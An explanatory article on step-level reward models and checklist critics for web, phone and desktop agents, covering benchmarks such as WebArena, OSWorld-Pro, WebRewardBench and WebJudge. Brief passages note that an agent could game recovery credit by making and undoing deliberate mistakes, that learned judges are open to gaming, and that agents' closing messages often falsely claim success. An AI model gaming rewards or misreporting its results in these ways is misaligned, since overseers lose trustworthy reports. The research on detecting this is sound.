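# Step-level reward models and checklist critics for web, phone and desktop agents

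## What is a step-level reward, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A step-level reward is a score for a single action within a longer task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Step-level rewards matter most in tasks that take many actions, such as those given to graphical user interface (GUI) agents. These are AI models that follow instructions in ordinary language by clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser, on a phone or on a desktop. Developers usually reward a GUI agent only for finishing the task, and step-level rewards add a score for each action along the way.

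### The agent's loop

A GUI agent works in a loop. It takes the instruction and an observation of the screen, picks one action, and gets a new observation, on which it bases the next action. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of working replica websites for testing agents. Each observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. The content can be a screenshot, the page's HTML code, or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements with each one's role (such as link), text and properties. Every element has a number. If the outline contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent presses that button with the command "click [1582]".

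Agents that work from pixels give screen coordinates instead. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a desktop environment, an agent controls the mouse and keyboard through short pieces of Python code. An attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or infeasible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A step consists of an action, the screen before it and, once the agent has executed the action, the screen after it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of screens and actions in one attempt.

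The screen shows only part of the true state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists application memory, network state, files and databases among the things that may be hidden. Researchers therefore model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a formal setting in which actions change a hidden state and the agent receives observations that reveal some of it. The agent needs its history as well as the current screenshot, and so does anyone judging its steps. For example, a product page looks the same whether or not the agent read the returns policy two screens ago.

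### A shopping task in eight steps

Take the instruction "find wireless headphones under $100 with free returns, put one pair in the basket, do not buy". An agent might carry it out like this:

| Step | Action | Screen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "wireless headphones" | A long list of results |
| 2 | Set the price filter to "under $100" | A shorter list |
| 3 | Open the first result | Product page of a $79 pair |
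| 4 | Open the returns panel | The buyer pays for return postage |
| 5 | Go back | The shorter list again |
| 6 | Open the second result | Product page of an $89 pair |
| 7 | Open the returns panel | Returns are free |
| 8 | Click "Add to basket", then stop | The basket icon shows "1" |

Steps 3 to 5 are a detour. They ruled out one pair and did no harm, but if the agent overlooked a "free returns" filter on the results page, using it would have reduced the task to five steps. The final screen is also ambiguous, because the "1" on the basket icon could be an item from an earlier session, and a slow server could have lost the new click.

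### How an agent usually gets its reward

An outcome reward is a single score for the whole trajectory, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Where developers control the environment, they can compute it with a rule-based check, a hand-written program that inspects the application's final state. For the headphones, the program would look up the basket in the shop's database and confirm that it holds one suitable pair and that no new order exists. It would not check the steps the agent took. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), which trains web agents by reinforcement learning, scores only the final goal because different trajectories can complete the same task.

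Five test environments and datasets recur in the research on step-level rewards.

- Mind2Web: Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with the actions that people took to complete them. These are recordings, so there is no live application whose final state a program could check.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and checks the agent's answer, the page it reached or the site's database.
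- WebArena-Lite, which comes from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. Its makers repaired 30 of them by hand and dropped tasks that span several websites.
- AndroidWorld: Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, wrote 116 tasks for 20 Android apps, with names, dates and numbers that change from run to run and a check that reads the state of the device.
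- OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, each with its own starting state and checking script.

Some of these checks give partial credit. For the task of turning on WiFi and opening an app, AndroidWorld awards half a point for each part, and OSWorld's scripts can also return a fraction. But both benchmarks still give a single score for the whole trajectory, after it ends.

### The credit assignment problem

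Suppose the eight-step run succeeds and earns a 1. A training method that uses only this reward reinforces all eight steps equally, so the agent becomes a little more likely to take the same detour next time. Now suppose a second run is identical through step 7, but the agent clicks "Buy now" at step 8 and earns a 0. The method counts searching for headphones and setting the price filter against the agent as much as the click that spent the user's money.

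The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem arises in GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. In GRPO, the part of the learning signal that comes from the outcome is the same for every step of an attempt.

With enough attempts, much of this averages out. "Buy now" appears only in failures, while the search for headphones also appears in successes, so the search gets a higher average score. But each run needs a live browser or an emulator, which makes many runs expensive. Averaging also doesn't penalize the detour if runs with it succeed as often as runs without it. With a plain 0-or-1 score, a successful run gets 1 whether it takes five steps or eight, unless developers discount late rewards or the step limit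 cuts the longer run short.

Longer tasks make the problem worse, because one number has to cover more steps. Hu and colleagues put trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, which looks high for much of the web research. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) reports the lengths of human demonstrations collected to train a step-level reward model for web agents. The median was about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, and some hard ones took more than 40. The headphone task would sit near the middle of that range.

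An outcome reward gives every step in a failed run the same zero, even if some of those steps made progress. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed attempts of GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks. They split each task into subgoals and recorded after every action which subgoals the agent had verifiably met. Some runs made substantial early progress and still failed, and the first few actions often brought the largest gains. Even in the strongest setting, 102 of the 165 runs failed.

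Some of the zeros were also wrong. In each of the four GPT-5.5 settings, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 runs that had done what the user asked but had been rejected by the automatic check, for instance over the format of an answer. These runs made up 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes in the corrected results. The reviewers looked only at rejected runs, so the audit does not measure how many accepted runs were failures. AndroidWorld may have a related weakness. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, reports that AndroidWorld has set-up routines that make impossible tasks less likely but no automated test that every random variant is feasible, so an agent could in principle earn a zero on an impossible task.

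### Scoring each step

A process reward is a score for an individual step; "step-level reward" is another name for it. Shang and colleagues write the outcome reward as R = V(g, τ), where a verifier V takes the instruction g and the trajectory τ and returns one number. A process reward model φ takes the same two inputs and returns one number per action:

(r₀, r₁, …, r_{T−1}) = φ(g, τ), where T is the number of actions.

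With invented numbers, the steps of the successful headphone run might get rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. In the run that ends with "Buy now", only the last reward would drop to 0. The search and the price filter would still get credit, and the 0 would mark the final click as the mistake.

A step critic is any model that scores or labels steps in this way. Some step critics are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others, called process reward models (PRMs), are trained for the purpose. Many critics of both kinds compare the agent's progress with a checklist of subgoals.

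A PRM predicts whether a step is good, whereas the program that looks up the basket in the database checks a stated condition. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this distinction and says that a learned judge brings back the opacity and openness to gaming that programmatic outcome checks had removed. Developers who add a PRM get a reward at every step, but some of those rewards will be wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the PRM errs and whether the agent can learn to exploit the errors.

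At run time, the agent can propose several actions, have a critic score them, and execute the one with the highest score. In training, the critic's scores determine which steps the learning method reinforces.

Kim and colleagues argue that a reward model used at run time has to help choose each action before the agent takes it, rather than judge whole attempts. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and a reward model can pick the best one, but an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight may buy eight non-refundable tickets. This argument is convincing for live websites and for actions with consequences. It is weaker for tasks that only look something up, and weaker still in a sandbox like OSWorld, where a developer can run eight whole attempts, resetting the virtual machine to a saved snapshot each time, and keep the best.

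The critic also has different evidence in the two uses. At run time it has to score "open the first result" before anyone has seen the returns policy of the $79 pair, while in training it can score that step after the attempt is over, taking steps 4 and 5 into account. A critic that scores steps well with hindsight may therefore do much worse at run time.

### From mathematics to clicks

Early work on step-level rewards for language models focused on mathematical reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and used about 800,000 of these labels to train a process reward model (PRM). Choosing among many sampled solutions, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems, clearly beating a reward model trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues had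 found little difference between the two kinds of supervision in 2022, on easier grade-school problems and with less data. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to select solutions, not to train the solver. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generated labels automatically. A model wrote eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the known answer; a softer version used the fraction that did. *Math-Shepherd* also used the resulting PRM to train solvers. One small model, Mistral-7B, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems, but training it with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8%, so the step-level scores account for a little over a third of the gain.

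This method does not carry over directly from algebra to agents, because an agent's clicks change the state of the website or device. To sample eight continuations from step 6 of the headphone task, a developer has to restore the shop to its exact step-6 state eight times. Restoring text only requires copying a string, but a virtual machine has to be restored from a snapshot each time, and restoring a live website may be impossible. Some actions, such as making a payment or messaging another person, also have effects that a reset on the agent's side can't undo.

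Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling a solution at its first incorrect step, and scored a whole solution by the probability that every step was correct. A GUI agent, however, can also recover from a mistake, for example by pressing the back button. Because a trajectory with a wrong turn can still end in full success, as the headphone run does, the position of the first mistake is much less informative about the outcome than it is in a proof.

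Individual steps are also difficult to check. Code has compilers and unit tests, and a calculation can be redone, but Shang and colleagues point out that GUI tasks offer no comparable automatic signal for most intermediate operations. The next screen often shows whether a click landed, but whether it was the right thing to click may become clear only several steps later. Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about verification in GUI environments, since an agent's work often leaves hard evidence, such as an address reached, a changed page or a confirmed database transaction. That evidence shows the application's state, which is enough to check what is in a basket but not whether opening the $79 pair at step 3 was sensible, given what the agent had seen by then.

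## What counts as a correct step when many paths reach the goal?

Researchers use at least five definitions of a correct step, and the same click can be labeled differently depending on which one they use. A step may count as correct if it matched what a person did in a recording, contributed to the final result, raised the chance of success, advanced a subgoal, or did what the agent intended. To interpret a critic's scores, a reader has to know which definition they are based on.

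### Matching a recorded action

The definition that is easiest to apply compares the agent's action with the one a person took on the same screen. Under the typical rules used in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a click is correct if it lands inside the recorded target's box, typed text if it matches the recorded text, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. This comparison requires no live application. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the agent sees each recorded screen in turn and predicts the next action.

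Most screens allow more than one sensible action, but the recording can confirm only one. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this partial verifiability. Suppose an agent in training proposes eight actions for one screen, of which two match the recorded action, four are valid alternatives and two are mistakes. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, GRPO subtracts the average reward (0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). The two matching actions get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each, so training pushes the agent away from the valid alternatives as strongly as from the mistakes. *GUI-Libra* reduces this effect by keeping the agent close to the model it started from and by shrinking the less reliable penalties.

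Matching recorded actions is also a weak predictor of how an agent does in a live application. *UItron* (2025) found that the same model consistently scored higher on live phone apps than on recordings. On recordings, one mismatch fails the whole task. An agent that matches 90% of steps, independently of one another, would pass only 43% of eight-step tasks, even if every mismatch were a valid alternative. *AMEX* (2024) manually rechecked part of Android in the Wild, an older collection of phone recordings, and found cases where the model's action and the recorded one were both correct although they touched different elements.

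Recording each task several times reduces the problem. *ElderBench* (2026) merges the recordings into a graph in which equivalent screens share a node and recorded actions connect the nodes. An agent can then switch partway from one person's route to another's, but it still fails if it takes a route that nobody recorded.

### Contribution and the chance of success

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for critics of desktop agents, counts a step as correct if it contributes to the trajectory's success, and expresses this as a change in probability. In slightly simplified notation, let V(s) be the probability of eventual success from situation s, which includes the current screen and what came before it. Reinforcement learning calls V a value function. A step that leads from s_t to s_{t+1} is

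- correct if V(s_{t+1}) > V(s_t),
- incorrect if V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t),
- redundant if V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t).

This definition needs no recording and doesn't favour one route over another. But V can't be read from the screen, and estimating it from repeated continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* did, takes a lot of resources in live applications. *CUARewardBench* instead relies on labels from expert annotators, who labelled only the steps that mattered most.

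V also depends on which agent continues from that point. Opening the wrong settings page barely matters to an agent that reliably notices and goes back, but it may cause a weaker one to fail. If V is the agent's own chance of success, a search that the agent always does first doesn't raise V, because the starting estimate already assumed the search.

Whether a step "contributes to success" can also be judged by what it did in the actual run. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a lenient version of this test for the human labels in its test set, CUAStepBench. A step is labeled wrong only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it.

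### Subgoals and execution

Another approach is to split the task into subgoals and check whether a step advanced one of them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the advance to be observable and meaningful, so an attempt that changes nothing does not count. The label depends on how someone split the task. Shang and colleagues point out that when milestones are fixed in advance, a valid route that skips them can go without credit.

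Under the narrowest definition, a step is correct if the action had its intended immediate effect. Shang and colleagues judge this separately from whether the action helped, because an agent can successfully carry out a bad idea. If it clicks "Buy now" and the order goes through, the step is correct by this definition even if buying was a mistake.

### The headphone task under five definitions

To compare the definitions, suppose a person has recorded the five-action route through the headphone task: search, set the price filter, tick "free returns", open the $89 pair, and add it to the basket. The subgoals are to list headphones under $100, find a pair with free returns, and put that pair in the basket. The probabilities below are invented and start at 60%.

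| Step | Matches the recording? | Contributed to the result? | Chance of success afterwards | Advanced a subgoal? | Executed as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Yes | Yes | 62% (up) | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Set the price filter | Yes | Yes | 70% (up) | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Open the $79 pair | No | No | 68% (down) | Debatable | Yes |
| 4. Open its returns panel | No such screen | No | 60% (down) | Yes | Yes |
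| 5. Go back | No such screen | No | 66% (up) | Debatable | Yes |
| 6. Open the $89 pair | No | Yes | 70% (up) | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Open its returns panel | No | Yes | 92% (up) | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Add to basket | Yes | Yes | 99% (up) | Yes | Uncertain |

Only the search and the price filter pass every test. Steps 6 and 7 fail the match because the person had used the returns filter and so had no reason to open the panel. Both steps were sensible for an agent that had missed the filter. Step 8 is uncertain in the last column because the "1" on the basket icon might be from an old item.

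At steps 4 and 7 the agent checks the returns policy for the same reason, but the probability falls 8 points at step 4 and rises 22 at step 7. The difference comes from what the panels showed, which was unfavorable at step 4 and favorable at step 7. The inequality scores that result together with the agent's decision to check. A fairer test would average over the screens that the action could have led to, and would credit the agent for both checks.

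### Hard cases

Typing into a search box can count as the wrong type of action even when it leads to the same screen as the recording. This happens when the recorded person clicked the box before typing, but the agent's typing command selects the box automatically. Phone recordings have a similar problem with commands such as "open app", which some agents lack. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* therefore scores a step only if the predicted action exists in both the benchmark and the agent's set of commands, and reports only tasks where at least 95% of steps meet this condition.

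The order in which an agent applies filters shouldn't matter, since ticking "free returns" before setting the price produces the same list. But if the recorded path sets the price first, matching against it marks ticking "free returns" first as wrong. Four independent filters can be applied in 24 orders, and no one will record them all. A list of subgoals avoids the problem only if it leaves the order open.

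Shortcuts let an agent skip screens. A web address that contains the search term and both filters would take the agent straight to the right list. A critic can credit this step if it checks the resulting screen, but not if it requires the agent to open the filter menu.

Exploratory scrolling is more contentious. Suppose the agent scrolls through the results page looking for a returns filter and finds none. Shang and colleagues have a category for reasonable information-gathering under genuine uncertainty and give it partial credit. Under Wan and colleagues' prompt, a step is "off path" and loses a little reward if an ideal agent that already knew the correct approach would not have taken it. They disagree over whether to judge a step by what the agent knew at the time or by what turned out to be true. Judging by what the agent knew seems fairer, and penalties for looking around could teach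 an agent to guess. But judging this way is harder for the critic, which has to keep track of everything the agent has seen.

Most definitions credit an agent for undoing its own mistake. In an example from Shang and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting opened the wrong page and went back. Their critic scored the return as useful, although the agent never found the setting. An agent could exploit this credit by making mistakes on purpose and reversing them. Wan and colleagues limit this by subtracting 0.05 for an off-path step and adding 0.05 for a correction, so the two cancel out.

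Redundant but harmless steps get the least consistent treatment:

- *CUARewardBench* largely leaves them out, because they do much less damage than incorrect steps and are harder to identify reliably.
- *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which labels whether the actions of computer-use agents stay on the user's task, drops clicks on empty areas and waiting before the labelling starts.
- Wang and colleagues keep them and label them as no progress.
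- Wan and colleagues have their critic treat an exact repeat with an already known result as an error, although their human labels count a step as wrong only if it does harm.

Whether such a step is harmless also depends on the step limit. With a limit of 15, three pointless clicks use up a fifth of the agent's steps.

### What a critic has to see first

Before the agent acts, a critic has the current screen, the history and the proposed action. With these it can compare the action with a recording, check whether a click will land on the intended button, and object to a click on "Buy now". It is harder to tell whether an action will make progress. For *Beyond Binary* (2026), three trained annotators sorted proposed phone actions into four levels instead of right and wrong. The most subjective boundary was between "suboptimal" actions and "distractors", which depended on whether the action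 made any functional progress. When a case was unclear, the team ran the action in an emulator to see whether the task moved forward.

The next screen is usually enough to judge whether an action executed, and often enough to judge whether it completed a subgoal. Whether the action contributed to the result can take much longer to show. For example, a wrong number in a spreadsheet may cause no visible problem until a formula uses it 20 steps later. Only a critic that scores finished trajectories can reliably judge a step by its contribution to the result.

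### OSWorld-Pro

Wang and colleagues tested how well people and language models can apply the subgoal definition. Their benchmark has 305 desktop tasks, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human labels. The tasks are long, averaging 9.2 subgoals, and the labelled trajectories average 55 steps. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. In an example from the annotators' guide, the four subgoals are to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name.

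The annotators answered four questions about every step, in this order:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

Clicking "New Slide" targets the second subgoal in the example, and if the slide appears, the click both advances and completes that subgoal. If a subgoal is infeasible, the answers to the last two questions are "no". Under the guide, checking a result counts as progress only if it reveals something that changes what the agent should do next. Closing a menu after a subgoal is finished still belongs to that subgoal but doesn't complete it again. If the agent starts over, only the final attempt can count as completing the subgoal. Under these rules, 59.8% of steps made progress and 10.6% completed a subgoal.

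For each task, a reviewer labelled the steps before seeing the annotator's answers. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. The researchers then gave language models the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from a whole trajectory and asked them the same questions. They scored people and models against the final human labels with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. The judge in the table is OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which tied for the best average.

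| Question | Agreement between people (kappa) | People (macro-F1) | Model judge (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge comes close to people on the target and on completion but falls far behind on feasibility and progress, which Wang and colleagues suspect are partly matters of interpretation. A menu option inside an unopened submenu looks unavailable until someone finds it. A step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug could count as progress or not, depending on whether the judge focuses on the feature or the bug.

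This fits the lower agreement between people, but it can't explain the whole gap, because people still scored above 90 on both questions. The instructions may be another cause, since the annotators had training and detailed written rules, while the judge's prompt asked for the same labels without defining feasibility or progress. The judge also labeled too few subgoals infeasible, at 5.1% of cases compared with 15.3% for people. With reasoning switched off, it did so in 9.7% of cases, so reasoning moved it further from the human rate.

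How much this matters depends on how the judge is used. The judge is nearly as accurate as human reviewers at counting finished subgoals, getting the final status right for 94.1% of subgoals compared with their 95.6%. But a step-level reward has to score the many steps that don't complete a subgoal, and for those it depends on the progress label.

The high human agreement also comes from unusually orderly tasks. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another in sequence, and annotators could assign a step only to the current subgoal, the next one, or none. With so few options, a kappa of 0.987 is not surprising, and it doesn't show that people would agree on tasks where the agent can take the subgoals in any order, as with the shopping filters. The 0.869 for progress is better evidence about agreement when many paths are open, since an agent can still reach a given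 subgoal by menu, shortcut or command. But the list still fixes which intermediate results have to appear and in what order.

Step labels also identify wasted steps that an outcome reward misses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent long stretches on irrelevant actions, and it once got stuck for 59 steps. GPT-5.6-Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9 and the open-weight MiniMax M3 took 21.2. Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps trying each impossible subgoal, compared with 39.8 for Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3.

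The model judge labelled the steps in these comparisons, so figures based on its progress labels are less reliable than those based on completion. It labelled 89.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's steps as progress, compared with 78.9% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Yet Opus 4.8 needed more steps per completed subgoal (6.7 against 4.9), perhaps partly because a single step can contain several actions. A reward for the share of steps that make progress would therefore favour Opus 4.8, even though it needed more steps to reach each subgoal.

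## How does a checklist critic score a step?

A checklist critic splits the instruction into subgoals, estimates how far an action advances the agent on each one, and averages the estimates into one score. *Web-Shepherd*, the reward model that Kim and colleagues trained for web agents, scores an action before the agent takes it, so it has to predict what a click will do.

Web-Shepherd comes in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (3B and 8B). Cost was one reason to train a small model instead of prompting a large one. Kim and colleagues estimate that 1,000 test cases cost $4.67 with the 3B version and $435.74 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

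### Writing the checklist

The critic starts from the instruction and the address of the first page. It writes a short paragraph about what the task involves and then a list of subgoals. For the headphone task, the list might be:

1. Search for wireless headphones.
2. Filter the results.
3. Find a pair with free returns.
4. Add one pair to the basket.

Kim and colleagues keep the checklist items coarse so that the list depends less on the layout of one website or on the order of the actions. For example, they merge "filter A" and "filter B" into a single subgoal, "filtering".

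Easy tasks typically have three or four checklist items, and medium and hard ones have four or five. On a hard task of median length, each item covers four or five steps on average, so the critic needs a way to credit partial progress.

### From labels to a score

For each proposed action, the critic receives the instruction, the checklist, the page's address and accessibility tree, the earlier actions with the agent's reasoning, and the new action with the reasoning behind it. One version also takes a screenshot. The critic writes a paragraph of feedback on whether the action moves the task forward, and then gives every checklist item one of three labels:

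- Yes: this action or an earlier one fully satisfies the item.
- In Progress: the agent has made meaningful partial progress on it.
- No: the agent has not satisfied the item, or the evidence is insufficient.

Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, to judge actions with a checklist. The model ranked the right action first on 33.5% of steps without the middle label, "In Progress", and on 40.7% with it.

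A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Web-Shepherd's score uses the probabilities at the point where the label appears, which carry more information than the label alone. For a checklist with L items, the score is

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)],

where the sum runs over the items. P(Yes) also includes the probability of near-synonyms such as "Done" and "Completed". The feedback comes before the labels, so a badly reasoned paragraph can distort all of them. To reduce this risk, Kim and colleagues generate five responses for each action and average the scores.

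Suppose the agent has searched for headphones and set the price filter. It now proposes two actions: opening the first result, or scrolling down to look for more filters. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Checklist item | Open first result: P(Yes), P(In Progress) | Item score | Scroll down: P(Yes), P(In Progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.99 |
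| 2. Filter the results | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.76, 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 3. Find free returns | 0.06, 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.03, 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4. Add to basket | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average | | **0.58** | | **0.51** |

The agent would open the first result. Nearly all of the difference in score comes from the third item, because the critic assigns a higher probability to finding the returns policy on a product page than to finding it by scrolling.

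The search item adds the same amount to both scores because "Yes" also covers work the agent has already done. The score therefore measures progress on the whole task rather than what this one action added. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, Kim and colleagues found that scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. But a wasted step late in a run can score higher than a useful one near the start. This doesn't affect the agent's comparison of actions on the same screen, but it would distort a comparison of raw scores from different steps.

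Using the probabilities also avoids ties. With labels alone, the first result would probably get Yes, Yes, In Progress and No, for a score of 0.625, and so would every other product page in the list. Kim and colleagues tested several scoring methods on their own benchmark. With labels alone from one response, the 8B model ranked the right action first at every step in only 14.8% of trajectories. Using the probabilities from one response raised this to 48.2%, and averaging them over five responses raised it to 63.7%. Fewer ties probably explain much of the first increase.

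### Why the critic writes out its judgment

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard method for this, the reward model gives each action a single number r. The probability that the preferred action a⁺ beats the rejected action a⁻ is

P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make this probability high for the pairs in the data. The checklist can be part of the input, but nothing in the training objective forces the model to use it.

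Kim and colleagues instead trained Web-Shepherd to reproduce written feedback and a label for each checklist item, token by token. For comparison, they trained a 3B version on the same data with the Bradley-Terry objective. This version was less accurate, especially on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training data. They concluded that it had not used the checklist well.

This result may be stronger evidence against having a critic output only a number than against training it on pairs. In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used pairs to train a critic that writes out a comparison before it picks an action, and it did better than Web-Shepherd on their benchmark.

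Kim and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, training one 3B model to assign rewards without a checklist and another to use a checklist without writing feedback. Both models were substantially less accurate. The checklist helps, but the model apparently also has to reason about the action before it fills in the labels.

### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to measure how well critics rank actions. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks, 69 from WebArena and 707 from Mind2Web. Each step has one preferred action, taken from a person's demonstration, and four rejected actions proposed by language models. The researchers used rules and a manual check to remove alternatives that would also have worked. They also supplied a reference checklist for every task.

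The critic scores all five actions, and the benchmark reports three measures:

- Mean reciprocal rank: the preferred action earns 1 if the critic ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The benchmark averages these values over all steps and reports them out of 100.
- Step accuracy: the share of steps at which the critic ranks the preferred action first.
- Trajectory accuracy: the share of tasks in which the critic ranks the preferred action first at every step.

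The table shows the results on the WebArena part, with text input and the reference checklists.

| Critic | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0 | 39.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 53.6% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.2 | 37.7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.2 | 36.2% | 0% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 91.1 | 85.5% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 97.8 | 95.7% | 85% |

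GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the Claude and Gemini models in the table came out in 2025. Newer models have replaced all four, so the gap is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the same prompt.

The WebArena part is also small. Its trajectory scores are all multiples of 5%, which implies 20 tasks, so 85% is 17 tasks and 15% is three. But the gap is also wide on the 200 Mind2Web tasks, which the benchmark divides into three groups. Across those groups, the 8B model's trajectory accuracy ranged from 51.3% to 61.2%, and GPT-4o's from 5.1% to 11.6%.

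Web-Shepherd's finer scores explain some of its lead, but not most of it. When Kim and colleagues used only its labels, averaged over five responses, the 8B model still reached a trajectory accuracy of 51.6% across the four parts of the benchmark. GPT-4o averaged about 10%.

Web-Shepherd's training data may have given it a further advantage. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied rejected actions for both the training set and the benchmark, so Web-Shepherd had already trained on the kinds of mistakes these models make. In both sets, a language model also wrote the reasoning for the preferred actions afterward, because the human demonstrations didn't include any. A trained critic might learn to recognize the style of that reasoning, which would not help it judge a real agent's proposals.

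Adding screenshots didn't reliably improve step accuracy. GPT-4o's fell from 53.6% to 37.7% on the WebArena part, while Web-Shepherd 3B's rose slightly on WebArena and fell on Mind2Web.

### Key points: a list for judging whole attempts

Some judges use a list of requirements to decide whether a finished attempt succeeded. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six web agents on 300 tasks on live websites, where no program could check the final state reliably. They had people grade the attempts and built WebJudge, an automatic judge, to reproduce those grades. It works in three stages:

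1. A language model extracts key points from the instruction, which are the explicit requirements for success. For the headphone task they would be wireless headphones, a price under $100, free returns, one pair in the basket, and no purchase.
2. The model describes every screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. A model looks at the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

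Selecting screenshots solves two problems with earlier judges. Some looked only at the last screen and missed evidence from the middle of the attempt, while others took in every screen and overloaded the model. In the headphone run, for instance, the evidence for free returns is on the panel the agent opened at step 7, not on the last screen. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message because Xue and colleagues found that such messages often contained false claims.

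With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of attempts. Xue and colleagues then trained a 7B model to select the screenshots, which cut the cost and raised agreement to 87.0%. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a judge of the same design, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, matched human judgments on 129 of 150 examples (86%). In the other 21, the judge rejected 14 successes and accepted 7 failures.

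Key points are conditions that the result must meet, while the items in Web-Shepherd's checklist are stages toward that result. Searching for headphones is a checklist item but not a requirement, because an agent that opened the right list through its web address could still satisfy every key point. The key points also include "no purchase", which none of the four checklist items covers.

WebJudge's verdict is an outcome reward, so it can't help the agent choose between opening the first result and scrolling down.

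### When the checklist is wrong

A step critic's accuracy depends on the quality of its checklist, and a checklist that looks plausible may not be useful. The next table gives step accuracy on the WebArena part of WebRewardBench with no checklist, with one the critic generated, and with the reference checklist.

| Critic | No checklist | Own checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.8% | 30.4% | 39.1% |
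| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.9% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | – | 94.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o improved a lot with the reference list but did slightly worse with its own list than with none. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, checklists made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, but it started below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five actions. The model probably gave many actions the same score, and the benchmark seems to count such ties as misses. The comparison is also imperfect because the models without a checklist rated each action from 1 to 5 instead of labelling items.

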